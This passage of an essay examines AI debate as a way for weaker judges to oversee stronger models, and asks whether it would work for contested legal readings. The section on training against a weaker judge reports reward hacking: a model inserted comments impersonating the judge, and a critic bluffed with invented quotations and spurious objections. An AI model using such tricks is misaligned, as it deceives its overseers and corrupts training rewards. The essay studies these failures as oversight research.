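5. The people who copied the wording knew of that ruling.
6. Nobody meant to change the meaning along the way.

The argument could easily run to 200 steps if it includes the documents behind every link. The whole argument fails if the neighbouring town got its wording from somewhere else.

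Such an argument is long and fragile enough to hide a flaw, and gaps in the archives may prevent either debater from finding it. The honest debater in the physics experiments knew the right answer, but a legal debater may not know that the argument's conclusion is wrong. If it had, say, a letter in which the clerk wrote that the rule covered any motor lorry, working or not, it would know that the argument had a flaw somewhere. The judge would then have to weigh one short argument against a long one, as with RSA-2048. Without the letter, neither side has any particular reason to suspect a mistake. The argument then doesn't meet the definition of an obfuscated argument, but the judge is no better protected against it.

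Finding the flawed step in the argument would also settle less in law than in physics. It would show that this history does not support allowing the memorial, but the truck might still fall outside the rule because of the rule's purpose.

Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when each basic claim has enough independent evidence behind it, using a majority vote among the pieces of evidence to correct errors. If each of the six links in the chain rests on one source that is right 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain holds only about 53 per cent of the time. With three independent sources per link and a majority vote, each link is right about 97 per cent of the time and the whole chain about 84 per cent. A historian of a national constitution may have that many sources for some links, but for a town by-law there may be only one draft and one set of minutes, in which case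 the honest debater has no stable version of the argument to offer.

### Weighing many considerations

Lawyers also argue cumulatively, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single point. A debater might defend the memorial by pointing to the purpose of the rule, the council's treatment of other monuments, decisions from other towns, and the oddity of fining a war memorial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention legal arguments, alongside empirical science, as cases where the truth depends on many uncertain pieces of evidence and stability should hold with a small ρ. They mention this only in passing, and their worked example concerns studies of a drug.

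The remark is plausible when the considerations clearly favour one side. Suppose 20 of 30 past decisions on objects like the truck support the memorial. The proportions are the same as in the studies example, so a random check would expose a false claim of a majority at least a quarter of the time, and obfuscation is much harder here than in a chain.

But legal authorities often rely on each other. Suppose 12 of the 20 decisions follow one early case in which the court misread its own by-law. That mistake undermines all 12 and reverses the majority. The judge would not find it by confirming that each decision allowed a monument to stay, because all 20 did. Tracing each decision's reasons back to their source would expose it in 12 of the 20. A debate about past decisions should therefore cover why each court decided as it did, as well as what it decided.

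The judge may not know which authorities are independent. The 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper acknowledged that asking the judge more questions cannot verify that pieces of evidence are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by someone outside the field, later discussed this limitation. In law, citations show some of the dependence, but they do not show when two court judges learned the same view from the same textbook.

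Some considerations can hardly be divided into independent pieces. Pfau suggested testing debate on whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another, when the judge cannot see the proof. Debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and he did not know what independent evidence for that would look like. Lawyers face a similar difficulty when they argue that one reading of a sentence is more natural than another.

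Most real legal arguments combine the two structures, with a chain of historical claims as one of several considerations. A broken link then removes only that consideration. But the completeness theorem requires stability at every point the debate might reach, so the honest prover still cannot safely include a fragile chain. It would have to leave out the history and win on the other considerations. If one side relies mainly on history and the other on a range of practical considerations, the second side has an advantage under these rules, whether or not its reading is better.

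### Whose words are ambiguous?

The OpenAI team also had trouble with shifting meanings, and they found a remedy for this problem. Barnes told Filan that in a puzzle about melting icebergs, a debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice and the air bubble inside it. The debater could then defend a weak version of a claim when the opponent attacked the claim itself, and rely on a strong version when the opponent asked how it supported the answer.

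The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent can ask a copy of the debater, saved when it made a statement, what it meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. It has to commit to one or risk contradicting itself when the opponent repeats the question. AI systems are easy to copy this way. For human debaters, Barnes and Christiano proposed questioning a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement.

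Cross-examination should work just as well on a debater's own words in a legal dispute. Suppose a debater says that the truck is "out of service". This could mean that nobody is driving it, which is also true of every parked car, or that nobody could ever drive it again, which the running engine counts against. A saved copy of the debater, asked which was meant, would have to answer before knowing which objection was coming.

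Neither debater wrote the word "vehicle" in the rule. The council did, and nobody can go back and ask what it meant when it voted. Its members may have disagreed about monuments or never thought of them. When a physics question turned out to be ambiguous, Barnes and Christiano let the debaters put questions to a "question-definer", who ruled on what the question meant without seeing the debate. They did not want debates to turn into arguments about definitions, which they regarded as mostly an artefact of the experiment. Barnes and colleagues also had trouble with questions where a reasonable case could be made for another answer, and hoped to reword them so that only one answer was correct. These choices were sensible for testing debate on physics, but they removed the kind of dispute that makes a legal reading contested.

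Cross-examination can still test a reading on other cases. The opponent could ask copies of the debater defending the memorial about a broken-down van abandoned on the grass, or a vintage bus on display for a weekend. A debater that has stretched the word to suit one case will probably contradict itself. But a careful debater could read the park rule either by the dictionary or by its purpose and answer every question about the van and the bus without contradiction. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post argued that the disputes people care about most are usually between nearly self-consistent worldviews, whose holders will never agree that each step of the other's argument is valid.

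## When the right answer is known, how much does debate help a weaker judge, and why?

On questions with an answer key, the measured effect of debate on judges' accuracy ranges from a gain of 28 percentage points to a loss of 25. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the debaters could give the judge. In some experiments they could quote a text that the judge had not read, and in others one of them was better than the judge at spotting mistakes. When verdicts also served as training rewards, an opponent could keep a model from learning tricks that fool the judge. A dispute over a text that everyone can read may offer only some of these advantages.

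### Quoting a text that the judge has not read

Parrish and colleagues had people debate reading-comprehension questions in 2022, first in one round and then in two, but neither format significantly improved judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported that debates between people did improve judges' accuracy on questions about stories the judges could not see. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

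Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then obtained a large gain with AI debaters. Each question concerned a science-fiction story of around 5,000 words and came with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Both debaters had the story and the judge did not. They argued for three rounds, in at most 150 words a turn, and software marked every quotation that matched the story exactly. The instructions told judges to trust only marked quotations. Judges picked the right answer this often:

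| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that read the whole story reached 92.5 per cent, so debate closed more than half of the gap between judging with no information and judging with the full text. More persuasive debaters also made judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. When people judged a debate wrongly, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen weak quotations. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on questions from the same collection, and judges' accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants brought no such gain.

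Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates where the judge can verify the evidence. Without the marked quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right.

These results are good evidence that debate would help an arbitrator find out what is in a contract file they haven't read. Software can check whether a debater has quoted clause 14 accurately, and if clause 31 makes an exception, the other debater has a strong incentive to quote it.

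The results are much weaker evidence about what the clauses mean, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated unambiguous. Like the rewording of the physics puzzles, this filter would remove every contested reading from a set of legal disputes.

### When the judge can read everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions. In three, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from a much weaker model to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

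When the article was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest again did better with debate than alone. Every judge did better reading the article than reading a debate. When nothing was hidden, most of the gain from debate disappeared. On the text-only questions, of the two judges moderately weaker than the debaters, one improved slightly after reading a debate and the other showed no clear change. The weakest judge and the judge as strong as the debaters both did worse with debate than alone.

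Debate still beat consultancy on all three types of task, but Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. They also looked separately at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have given anyway. A lone consultant was about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges became much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. An arbitrator who reviews a single AI draft could expect the same tradeoff from adding an opposing system, which would expose more bad drafts but also lead the arbitrator to reject some good ones.

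The park rule is too short for quotation to help. But a court judge may not have time to read an entire statute and its history, and debate can then partly substitute for reading them. The results with hidden articles suggest that reading the text is better when the judge has time.

Two models that both know the subject may also help a judge more by cooperating than by debating. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used expert-level questions with nothing hidden. Judges were right 49.2 per cent of the time after standard debates, and 62.1 per cent when the two models looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their minds. The method assumes that both models reason honestly. In the case of the truck on its pedestal, the models would probably soon identify the choice between words and purpose as the source of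 their disagreement. If one model then gave way, the judge would have an agreed answer. Researchers can check how often such agreement is right on science questions, but nobody could do that here.

### A critic with a better eye for mistakes

A judge who has read everything can still miss a flaw that a debater notices. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

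They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles right solutions and wrong ones. If 61 per cent of solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them is 61 per cent accurate but scores only 0.38 out of 1 in macro-F1.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. The lower figure comes from a pair whose gain shrank from 14 points to about 7 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. Mostly, judges stopped approving wrong solutions. Two conditions held for all three successful pairs and failed for both of the others:

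- The critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution.
- The judge checked the critic's objections for itself, where judges in the unsuccessful pairs tended just to summarise them.

The second condition is clear in the transcripts. In the successful pairs, judges did some checking of their own in at least 91 per cent of their correct verdicts after a full debate. In one unsuccessful pair, hearing a critic's opinion made the judge less careful, and that share fell from 82 per cent without a critic to 31 per cent with one. Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The experiment also can't show which condition matters more, since the two always held or failed together.

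Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later replies changed almost no verdicts. This is good news for a one-off legal procedure, since one independent critique takes much less work than a long exchange. But the experiment therefore provides little evidence about the back-and-forth on which the theory of debate depends. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, and a commenter on the researchers' later write-up complained that the method sounded more like a grader with some help than like adversarial debate.

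*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds mathematics problems and reports gains in plain accuracy. For the judge-critic pairs that benefited, accuracy rose by about 11 points on the logic puzzles, 8 on programming and between 2.5 and 5 on mathematics. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that even the better judges were largely accepting the critic's view without checking it. In one successful pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong, although some of that drop is to be expected because critics tend to go wrong on hard problems.

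Such deference is harmless only while the critic is reliable. Earlier in 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that when both debaters freely chose their positions, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges tended to accept a plausible argument when both debaters were wrong.

Many tasks in legal disputes suit a good critic. Suppose the debater defending the memorial says a court once held that a tram on a plinth was not a vehicle. The opponent reads the decision and finds that the court called the tram a vehicle but let it stay because the town had issued a permit. The judge can confirm this by reading one paragraph. A researcher could also measure whether the critic catches such errors better than the judge does, because the decision shows the right answer.

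Suppose both debaters report the tram case accurately but disagree about what follows from it. One says that it confirms the dictionary meaning of "vehicle", and the other that it shows courts finding a way to spare monuments. To know whether the critic is better than the judge at settling such disagreements, someone would need to know which of them is right more often. The critic may have read more cases and be harder to answer, but that doesn't establish that it is right more often. Checking also helps less here, because a judge can run a program on the input that the critic says will break it but has no comparable test for the claim that purpose matters more than wording. The judge can only weigh the argument or defer to the critic, and in the experiments deference helped only because the critic was usually right.

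### Training against a weaker judge

All of these experiments except Arnesen's used models that had already been trained. Training a model with a judge's verdicts as rewards creates a further problem called reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where the rewards come from an AI judge. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as judge, and used the answer key only to measure the results.

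Without an opponent, the model soon learned to cheat by adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or the other player. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of solutions contained such comments, and by 60 per cent of the way through, nearly all did. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up as training continued. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3 per cent. The two-point gain from adding a critic is modest, but the stability matters more because, without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should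 stop.

The success depended on a word limit. In trial runs without one, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless something restrains them. They also acknowledge that a tight limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. This would be a serious problem in law, where explaining why a 1921 by-law didn't borrow its wording from a highways statute could easily take more than 150 words.

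Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. Their solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that the Wells team's model had already nearly mastered its easier problems, and suspect that this led the team to weaken it by limiting how long it could reason. That may explain the difference, but two experiments with different models and problems are not enough to be sure.

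Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened the judge further by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to bluff, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Replies had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests on finished models, so they may be most useful when training has taught a critic to bluff and the judge cannot check its claims alone.

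Some of this protection should carry over to law. An opponent doesn't need an answer key to point out that a legal brief contains a fake comment from the judge, and software can catch an invented quotation. But the critic also learned to complain about ambiguities in the mathematics problems, such as whether a question meant real or complex numbers. These complaints rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, but they would be more troublesome in law, where such an ambiguity may decide the case. A judge can't dismiss the question of whether "vehicle" includes a truck that nobody drives as nitpicking. A critic trained on legal verdicts might well learn to find such ambiguities everywhere, including in texts that nearly all lawyers consider clear.

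An opponent might not correct a judge's bias towards literal readings either, since both debaters could learn to win by citing dictionary definitions. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question about their results is whether they carry over to questions without verifiable answers.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Real judges usually come to a dispute with opinions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct mistaken ones. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The experiments involved 507 people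 in five conditions.

With an ordinary debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is not a significant change. The gain from debate partly reflects the low starting point, since people who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would also have improved by almost 9 points, to about 50 per cent. The 57.6 per cent is also far below the 88 per cent that Khan and colleagues' judges reached with verified quotations.

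Debate did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. Among judges not instructed to hold a false belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent correct, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48. Most of the others did not change significantly. When Carro and colleagues instructed judges to hold false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4 to 20 per cent correct and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13 to 8. One explanation they offer is that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of these facts were probably in the AI judges' training data, so the debates could add little.

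In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), Rahman and colleagues recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and climate change and compared debate with consultancy on disputed factual claims. Debate helped then too, although people gained less than in the later study, according to Carro and colleagues.

Claims about climate change are controversial because many people reject them, but evidence can still show who is right, so researchers can count it as a correction when a debate moves a sceptic towards the evidence. A court judge who prefers dictionary meanings also has a prior belief, and a debate about the truck might persuade that judge to consider the purpose of the rule. Lawyers disagree about whether this would be a correction or a mistake. The experiments suggest that debate can change settled opinions, at least in people, but for contested readings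 that could be a benefit or a danger.

### Panels of judges

Panels of court judges decide many appeals, so it matters whether a debate helps a group more than it helps one person. When Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges' answers and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When they gave more confident judges more weight, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. People who discussed the question in a group after the debate did not become more accurate, going from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent.

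AI panels did worse. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent during the discussion. Discussion helped panels of seven that mixed models and personas, whose accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Panels of seven copies of the same model did not improve, and adding judges did not significantly help any type of panel.

The copies also tended to follow the majority. In panels of three that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25 per cent of the time, and judges in the majority 8 per cent. Minority judges who were right changed their answer more often than those who were wrong, though the evidence is not conclusive. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern.

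Pressure to agree doesn't depend on the subject, so it would probably affect a panel of identical models in a legal case too. A unanimous verdict on the truck would therefore be weak evidence that the panel was right. Voting separately avoids the pressure but, as with the polled lawyers, it would not correct a preference for dictionary definitions shared by most of the panel.

### Contract questions with an answer key

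LegalBench is a large open collection of legal questions with labelled answers. By October 2026, the best single model answered 88.56 per cent correctly, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026). *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* (Johnson, Bilgin and Licato, 2026) compared two-round debates between two "advocates" alone with the same debates plus a judge model, using LegalBench's contract tasks. Adding the judge improved accuracy in all three setups, each of which used one model for every role.

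Johnson and colleagues measured what a judge adds to a debate, so their result isn't evidence that debate improves legal answers. To measure what debate adds, they would have had to compare a judge's answers after a debate with a judge's answers without one or after a consultancy.

The labels also limit what any such study can show. If good lawyers disagree about a clause, the answer key still lists only one reading, and a judge persuaded of the other is marked wrong. Answer keys can be unreliable even in programming. Elasky and colleagues found problems, while preparing their experiments, where the official tests did not match the written task, and the debate transcripts helped to reveal them. If a debate repeatedly ended against a LegalBench label, that might likewise be a sign that the label is wrong or that the clause has two defensible readings.

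Most legal disputes mix questions that have an answer key with questions that do not. The argument over the truck and the tram could include all of these:

| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the debater quote the park rule correctly? | The text of the rule |
| Did the court in the tram case decide what the debater says it did? | The published decision |
| Has a higher court since overruled that decision? | Later decisions |
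| Is a tram with a permit enough like a truck without one? | Nothing that both sides accept |
| Should the words or the purpose of the rule govern? | Nothing that both sides accept |

The experiments give good reason to expect that debate would help with the first three questions, particularly if the judge has not read the decisions and can check the quotations. Better answers might also change the outcome. A judge who favoured the memorial only because of the misreported tram case would have to reconsider once the opponent produced the actual decision, and might then order the truck's removal or allow it to stay for a different reason. Either way, the judge would have accurate information, but the experiments do not show that debate would make the better reading more likely to win.

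## What would a correct verdict be when lawyers disagree about the text?

Debate can favour the better reading only if one reading is better, and legal philosophers disagree about what would make a reading better. Some think nearly every dispute has a right answer, even if no one can prove it. Others think a court sometimes has to choose because the law does not settle the answer. A lawyer might also hold that a reading is right only under a particular method of interpretation, or that a verdict is good enough if it follows a fair hearing.

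### A right answer that nobody can prove

Ronald Dworkin, a longtime critic of Hart, argued that contested legal questions can have right answers. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday. Tom sues to enforce it, and Tim replies that Sunday contracts are sacrilegious. The community is divided on whether they are. Very few legislators had the question in mind when they voted, and the legislature is now evenly split on it.

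Dworkin thinks Tom's case may still have a right answer. Lawyers treat "valid" and "not valid" as the only two options, and uncertainty about which one applies does not show that neither does. Richard III either murdered the princes in the Tower or he didn't, even though historians are unsure which.

One can object that there was a fact about Richard, whereas in Tom's case we already know all the facts. Dworkin calls the idea behind this objection the demonstrability thesis. According to the thesis, a claim cannot be true if it still cannot be proved to every rational person once everyone knows all the physical facts and what everybody did and thought.

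His reply uses a game about *David Copperfield*. The players agree to call a statement about David true if it fits what Dickens wrote better than its denial does, by better explaining why David acted as he did. They might argue about whether David had an affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth. Dickens never said whether he did, and no experiment could settle it. Yet the players often agree, and when they disagree they can still recognize an opponent's good argument. A philosopher who told them there was nothing to be right about would probably find, after playing for a while, that he had views of his own and could defend them.

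Dworkin thinks legal argument works much like this game. A legal claim is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it over its opposite. One justification is better than another if it fits more of the settled law or, when both fit equally well, if it is superior as political morality. Ties are possible, as they are in the game, where nothing in the novel bears on whether David had type-A blood. But a developed legal system contains so much settled law that Dworkin expects ties to be extremely rare. He admits that he has not ruled out a philosophical argument to the contrary.

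Debaters could help a judge assess how well each reading fits past decisions. Suppose the council has already ordered a broken-down bus out of the park and let a steam engine stay on display. A debater who thinks the rule covers every vehicle has to explain the steam engine, and one who thinks it covers only noisy or dangerous vehicles has to explain the bus. The judge can look up both decisions. But if the two theories fit about equally well, the debate turns to political morality, where Dworkin claims that there can be a right answer but not that anyone can prove it. That may be good philosophy, but debate needs a judge who can settle the last small question the argument comes down to.

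### Choosing where the rule gives out

Hart explained the penumbra more fully in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). It arises partly from vague language, and partly because people who make rules cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. A council that bans vehicles from a park has decided that peace there is worth excluding cars, buses and motorcycles, but not whether it is worth more than children's pleasure in an electric toy car. When a child brings one to the park, someone has to choose, and the choice makes the council's aim more definite. Principles of interpretation can reduce the number of such choices but cannot eliminate them, because the principles are also general rules whose words need interpreting.

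The choice need not be arbitrary. Whoever decides should ask whether the new case resembles the plain ones closely enough in relevant respects. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* describes a 1956 paper in which Hart treated discretion as reasoned and constrained, a middle ground between choosing arbitrarily and applying a definite rule. On this view, a court judge can choose well or badly even if the law did not already require either outcome.

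Fuller objected to Hart's settled core, not to the penumbra. He thought that even a plain case is plain only because readers can see what the rule is for. He imagines a statute that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller suggests that a court judge could release the passenger and fine the other man without being unfaithful to the law. The court judge doesn't even need to know a rule's exact purpose. A noisy car has to stay out of the park whether the park rule protects quiet or people out for a stroll.

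Purpose settles a case like that because every plausible purpose supports the same reading. A truck on a pedestal makes no noise and causes no accidents, so a ban meant to prevent either would allow the memorial. But in Fuller's story some citizens oppose the memorial as an eyesore, and if the council also wanted to protect the view, its purposes conflict. This is the kind of unsettled aim Hart had in mind. Hart also declined to count purposes as part of the law, partly because doing so would suggest that every legal question is as open as the hard ones. Fuller himself conceded that judges can abuse appeals to purpose. A judge who believes absinthe is wholesome could reason that a ban on selling it aims to promote health and therefore requires everyone to drink it.

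Another objection to Hart's view is that the loser is held to a rule that the court made after the event. Hart accepted this for standards such as reasonable care, where people may learn only afterwards what the law expected of them. In *Hard Cases* (1975, reprinted in *Rights*, 1992), Dworkin points out that if a claim is doubtful, the court will surprise one side whatever it decides. He would let the stronger argument decide whose expectations were better justified. This is a good answer if one argument is stronger, but Hart doubts that this is so in some of these cases.

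If Hart is right, accuracy is the wrong measure for a debate about the penumbra, since neither reading was correct before the court decided. Debate could still help a court judge choose, by showing how much noise the toy car makes and what the children would lose under a ban. It could also help establish whether a case is in the penumbra, which debaters can be wrong about.

Training on such cases is more worrying. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* compares two games. In an ordinary game, the official scorer's rulings are final but can be mistaken, because the scorer can misapply the scoring rule. In the game that Hart calls "scorer's discretion", the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so a player who states the score can only be predicting the scorer's choice. A model rewarded for winning debates about the penumbra is in a similar position, because there is no correct reading for it to learn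 and it can only learn what persuades the judge.

### Correct under a method

Some lawyers look for a text's original meaning, which is roughly what its words meant to the public when it became law. Others ask what the legislature was trying to achieve. On the third view, a reading is correct or incorrect only relative to such a method. Dworkin lists three tests that a lawyer might apply to the word "sacrilegious", and they make Tom's case look quite different:

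| Test | What the debaters would argue about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The word covers only what most of those who voted for the statute had in mind, or would have accepted if asked | The legislators' views | Probably valid, since an even split gives no majority |
| The statute changes earlier law only as far as the indisputable core of its words requires | Whether Sunday contracts fall within that core | Valid, since the community is divided |
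| The word has whichever meaning best serves the principles and policies that justify the statute | What those principles and policies are | Could go either way |

The first two tests replace a question that divides the community with one that evidence can mostly answer. Dworkin replies in this way to people who think that vague words must leave the law vague. He argues that a legal system can have a clear rule for dealing with a vague word.

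Tom, however, asked whether he could enforce his contract. If the third test makes the contract invalid, telling him that each verdict is correct under its own test doesn't help. The dispute moves to which test to apply, as it did with the truck.

A defender of this view can reply that the choice is not always open. Dworkin says that which ground rules a legal system follows is a question of fact. If courts somewhere have applied one test consistently for decades, a debater can prove it from the published decisions. But this reply doesn't work where courts disagree about methods. Even where they agree, it may be only on principles that use words like "intention" and "purpose", which Dworkin grants can be as vague in their own way as "sacrilegious".

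The question for debate should therefore name the method of interpretation. "Does the rule forbid the truck?" becomes "Does the rule forbid the truck if words carry their ordinary meaning?" A court could run one debate for each method that lawyers in its jurisdiction take seriously. If every debate ends the same way, the court can decide the case without choosing a method. If not, the judge at least knows that the outcome depends on that choice and can defend the choice openly.

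### A fair hearing

Perhaps a verdict is good if the judge heard the reasons on both sides fairly and decided on the strength of them. Fuller gives this view some support. He thinks people decide better what ought to be done when they exchange views and imagine other situations, and that this can clarify their aims as well as the means. Hart describes legislatures that require a "fair rate" and leave a regulator to set the figure, sometimes only after hearing arguments for and against. He says such questions have no uniquely correct answer, only a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. If so, it makes sense to judge the decision largely by how well the regulator heard and weighed those interests.

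But a court judge can listen carefully to both sides and still misapply a clear rule. If a fair hearing were enough to make a verdict correct, an appeal court could criticise the hearing but never the ruling. Hart's scorer also has a duty to apply the scoring rule, and a scorer who records a run for a batsman who never moved has made a mistake, however patiently they listened to the players.

The best reply is the weaker claim that a fair hearing makes a verdict acceptable when the reasons leave more than one reading open, but cannot justify a reading that the text clearly excludes. This claim fits Hart's view, though someone still has to decide which readings are open.

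Debate looks most promising on this view because it is already a kind of hearing. But accuracy figures from stories and mathematics problems are weak evidence of whether it is a good one, because a debater may win with its most quotable argument and never mention its best. To assess the hearing, one would need to know whether the judge heard the points that good lawyers on each side would have raised.

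### Is either debater lying?

The case for debate rests on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For this to help a judge choose between two readings of a text, four things have to be true:

1. One of the readings is false.
2. The debater defending it can tell that it is false.
3. The opponent can expose a flaw in the argument for it.
4. The judge recognises the flaw once the opponent has pointed it out.

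Questions about a short story the judge has not read come close to meeting all four conditions, at least when the judge can verify quotations.

On Dworkin's view the first condition nearly always holds. The second is doubtful, because competent lawyers sincerely disagree and a debater may be just as convinced as its opponent. Researchers can measure what a debater believes, but the measurement may not distinguish a mistaken belief from a correct one. Even a debater with perfect insight would have trouble with the fourth condition, because the judge could fully understand its better justification of the settled law and still reject it without being irrational.

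On Hart's view, cases in the penumbra fail the first condition, because neither reading is false until somebody chooses one. Fuller would say one reading is false wherever the rule's purposes agree. In those cases the other three conditions look realistic too. Most opponents could explain what is wrong with the argument about absinthe, and most judges would see it.

If correctness depends on the method of interpretation, whether the first condition holds depends on how the question is worded. Suppose one debater argues that the rule forbids the truck when its words are given their dictionary meanings, and the other argues that the rule permits the truck when it is read according to its purpose. Both may be right, since these claims don't contradict each other. If the question specifies a method, one of the readings can be false, and the other conditions hold to the extent that the method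 is clear.

The fair-hearing view also fails the first condition whenever more than one reading is acceptable. The main danger is then that a debater will leave out an inconvenient decision. It can do this without saying anything false, and the opponent can correct the omission only if it knows about the decision.

So a debater could argue for either Tom or Tim, believe everything it says, and still lose, because honesty is no longer tied to one side. If both debaters are honest in 100 training debates, the 100 losing performances go unrewarded despite being honest, and the model learns from whatever else distinguished the winners.

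Misquoting a source is still a lie on all four views. Suppose Tim's debater reports a speech in which a legislator called Sunday contracts the statute's main target, and no such speech exists. The debater could have checked the claim, and the opponent can produce the record for the judge to read. An opponent can also expose a debater that exaggerates how much lawyers agree. If the debater says that no serious lawyer doubts its reading, the opponent can name several who do. It is harder to catch a debater that overstates its own confidence.

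Debate should therefore help eliminate readings that depend on false claims of this kind, and some contested readings may have no other support. If both readings survive, the premise about lying gives the judge no reason to prefer the reading that wins the debate.

### Good verdicts with misleading reasons

Courts also give reasons, which guide later cases. In *Hard Cases*, Dworkin argues that a court can justify a decision by a principle only if the principle is consistent with earlier decisions that still stand, and with what the court would decide in hypothetical cases. His example is *Spartan Steel*, an English case in which a factory sued contractors for its losses after they cut the cable that supplied its power. A court might reject such a claim on the principle that nobody has to pay for remote or unexpected losses caused by carelessness. It would then have to reconcile that principle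 with decisions that let people recover losses caused by careless misstatements. Pointing out that misstatements come under a different rule would not be enough.

Suppose a court enforces Tom's contract after a debate in which Tom's debater had two good arguments, both based on true statements. One was that no legislator had mentioned Sundays. The other was that shops in the area trade on Sundays and hardly anyone minds. Either argument would have won, but the debater used only the first.

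A year later, someone sues over a contract to film an advertisement in a cemetery chapel. No legislator mentioned that either, so a court that follows the reasoning in Tom's case would probably enforce the contract. If Tom had won because hardly anyone objected, the court would have asked how people feel about filming in the chapel and might well have refused to enforce it. Holland and colleagues describe a debater's freedom to choose among winning arguments, and Tom's debater used that freedom. The verdict for Tom may have been acceptable, but the arguments his debater chose misled the later court about what the statute covers.

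Tim's debater had little incentive to prevent this. It was rewarded only if Tim won, so it gained nothing by showing that Tom should win for a different reason. A court that wants reliable reasons might need to hold a second debate after the verdict about which reason to adopt. The debaters could test each reason on imagined cases like the one about the chapel. Fuller thought that such cases help interpreters understand a statute as a whole by pulling their minds first in one direction and then in another.

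Later courts have some protection against bad reasons. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* points out that there is no single method for determining what rule a past decision stands for. A court can narrow the rule by finding a relevant difference between the cases, or widen it by dropping a restriction. Private arbitration awards do not generally bind later arbitrators, but the American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on past construction awards, so their reasons may influence new drafts even if no human arbitrator has decided to follow them.

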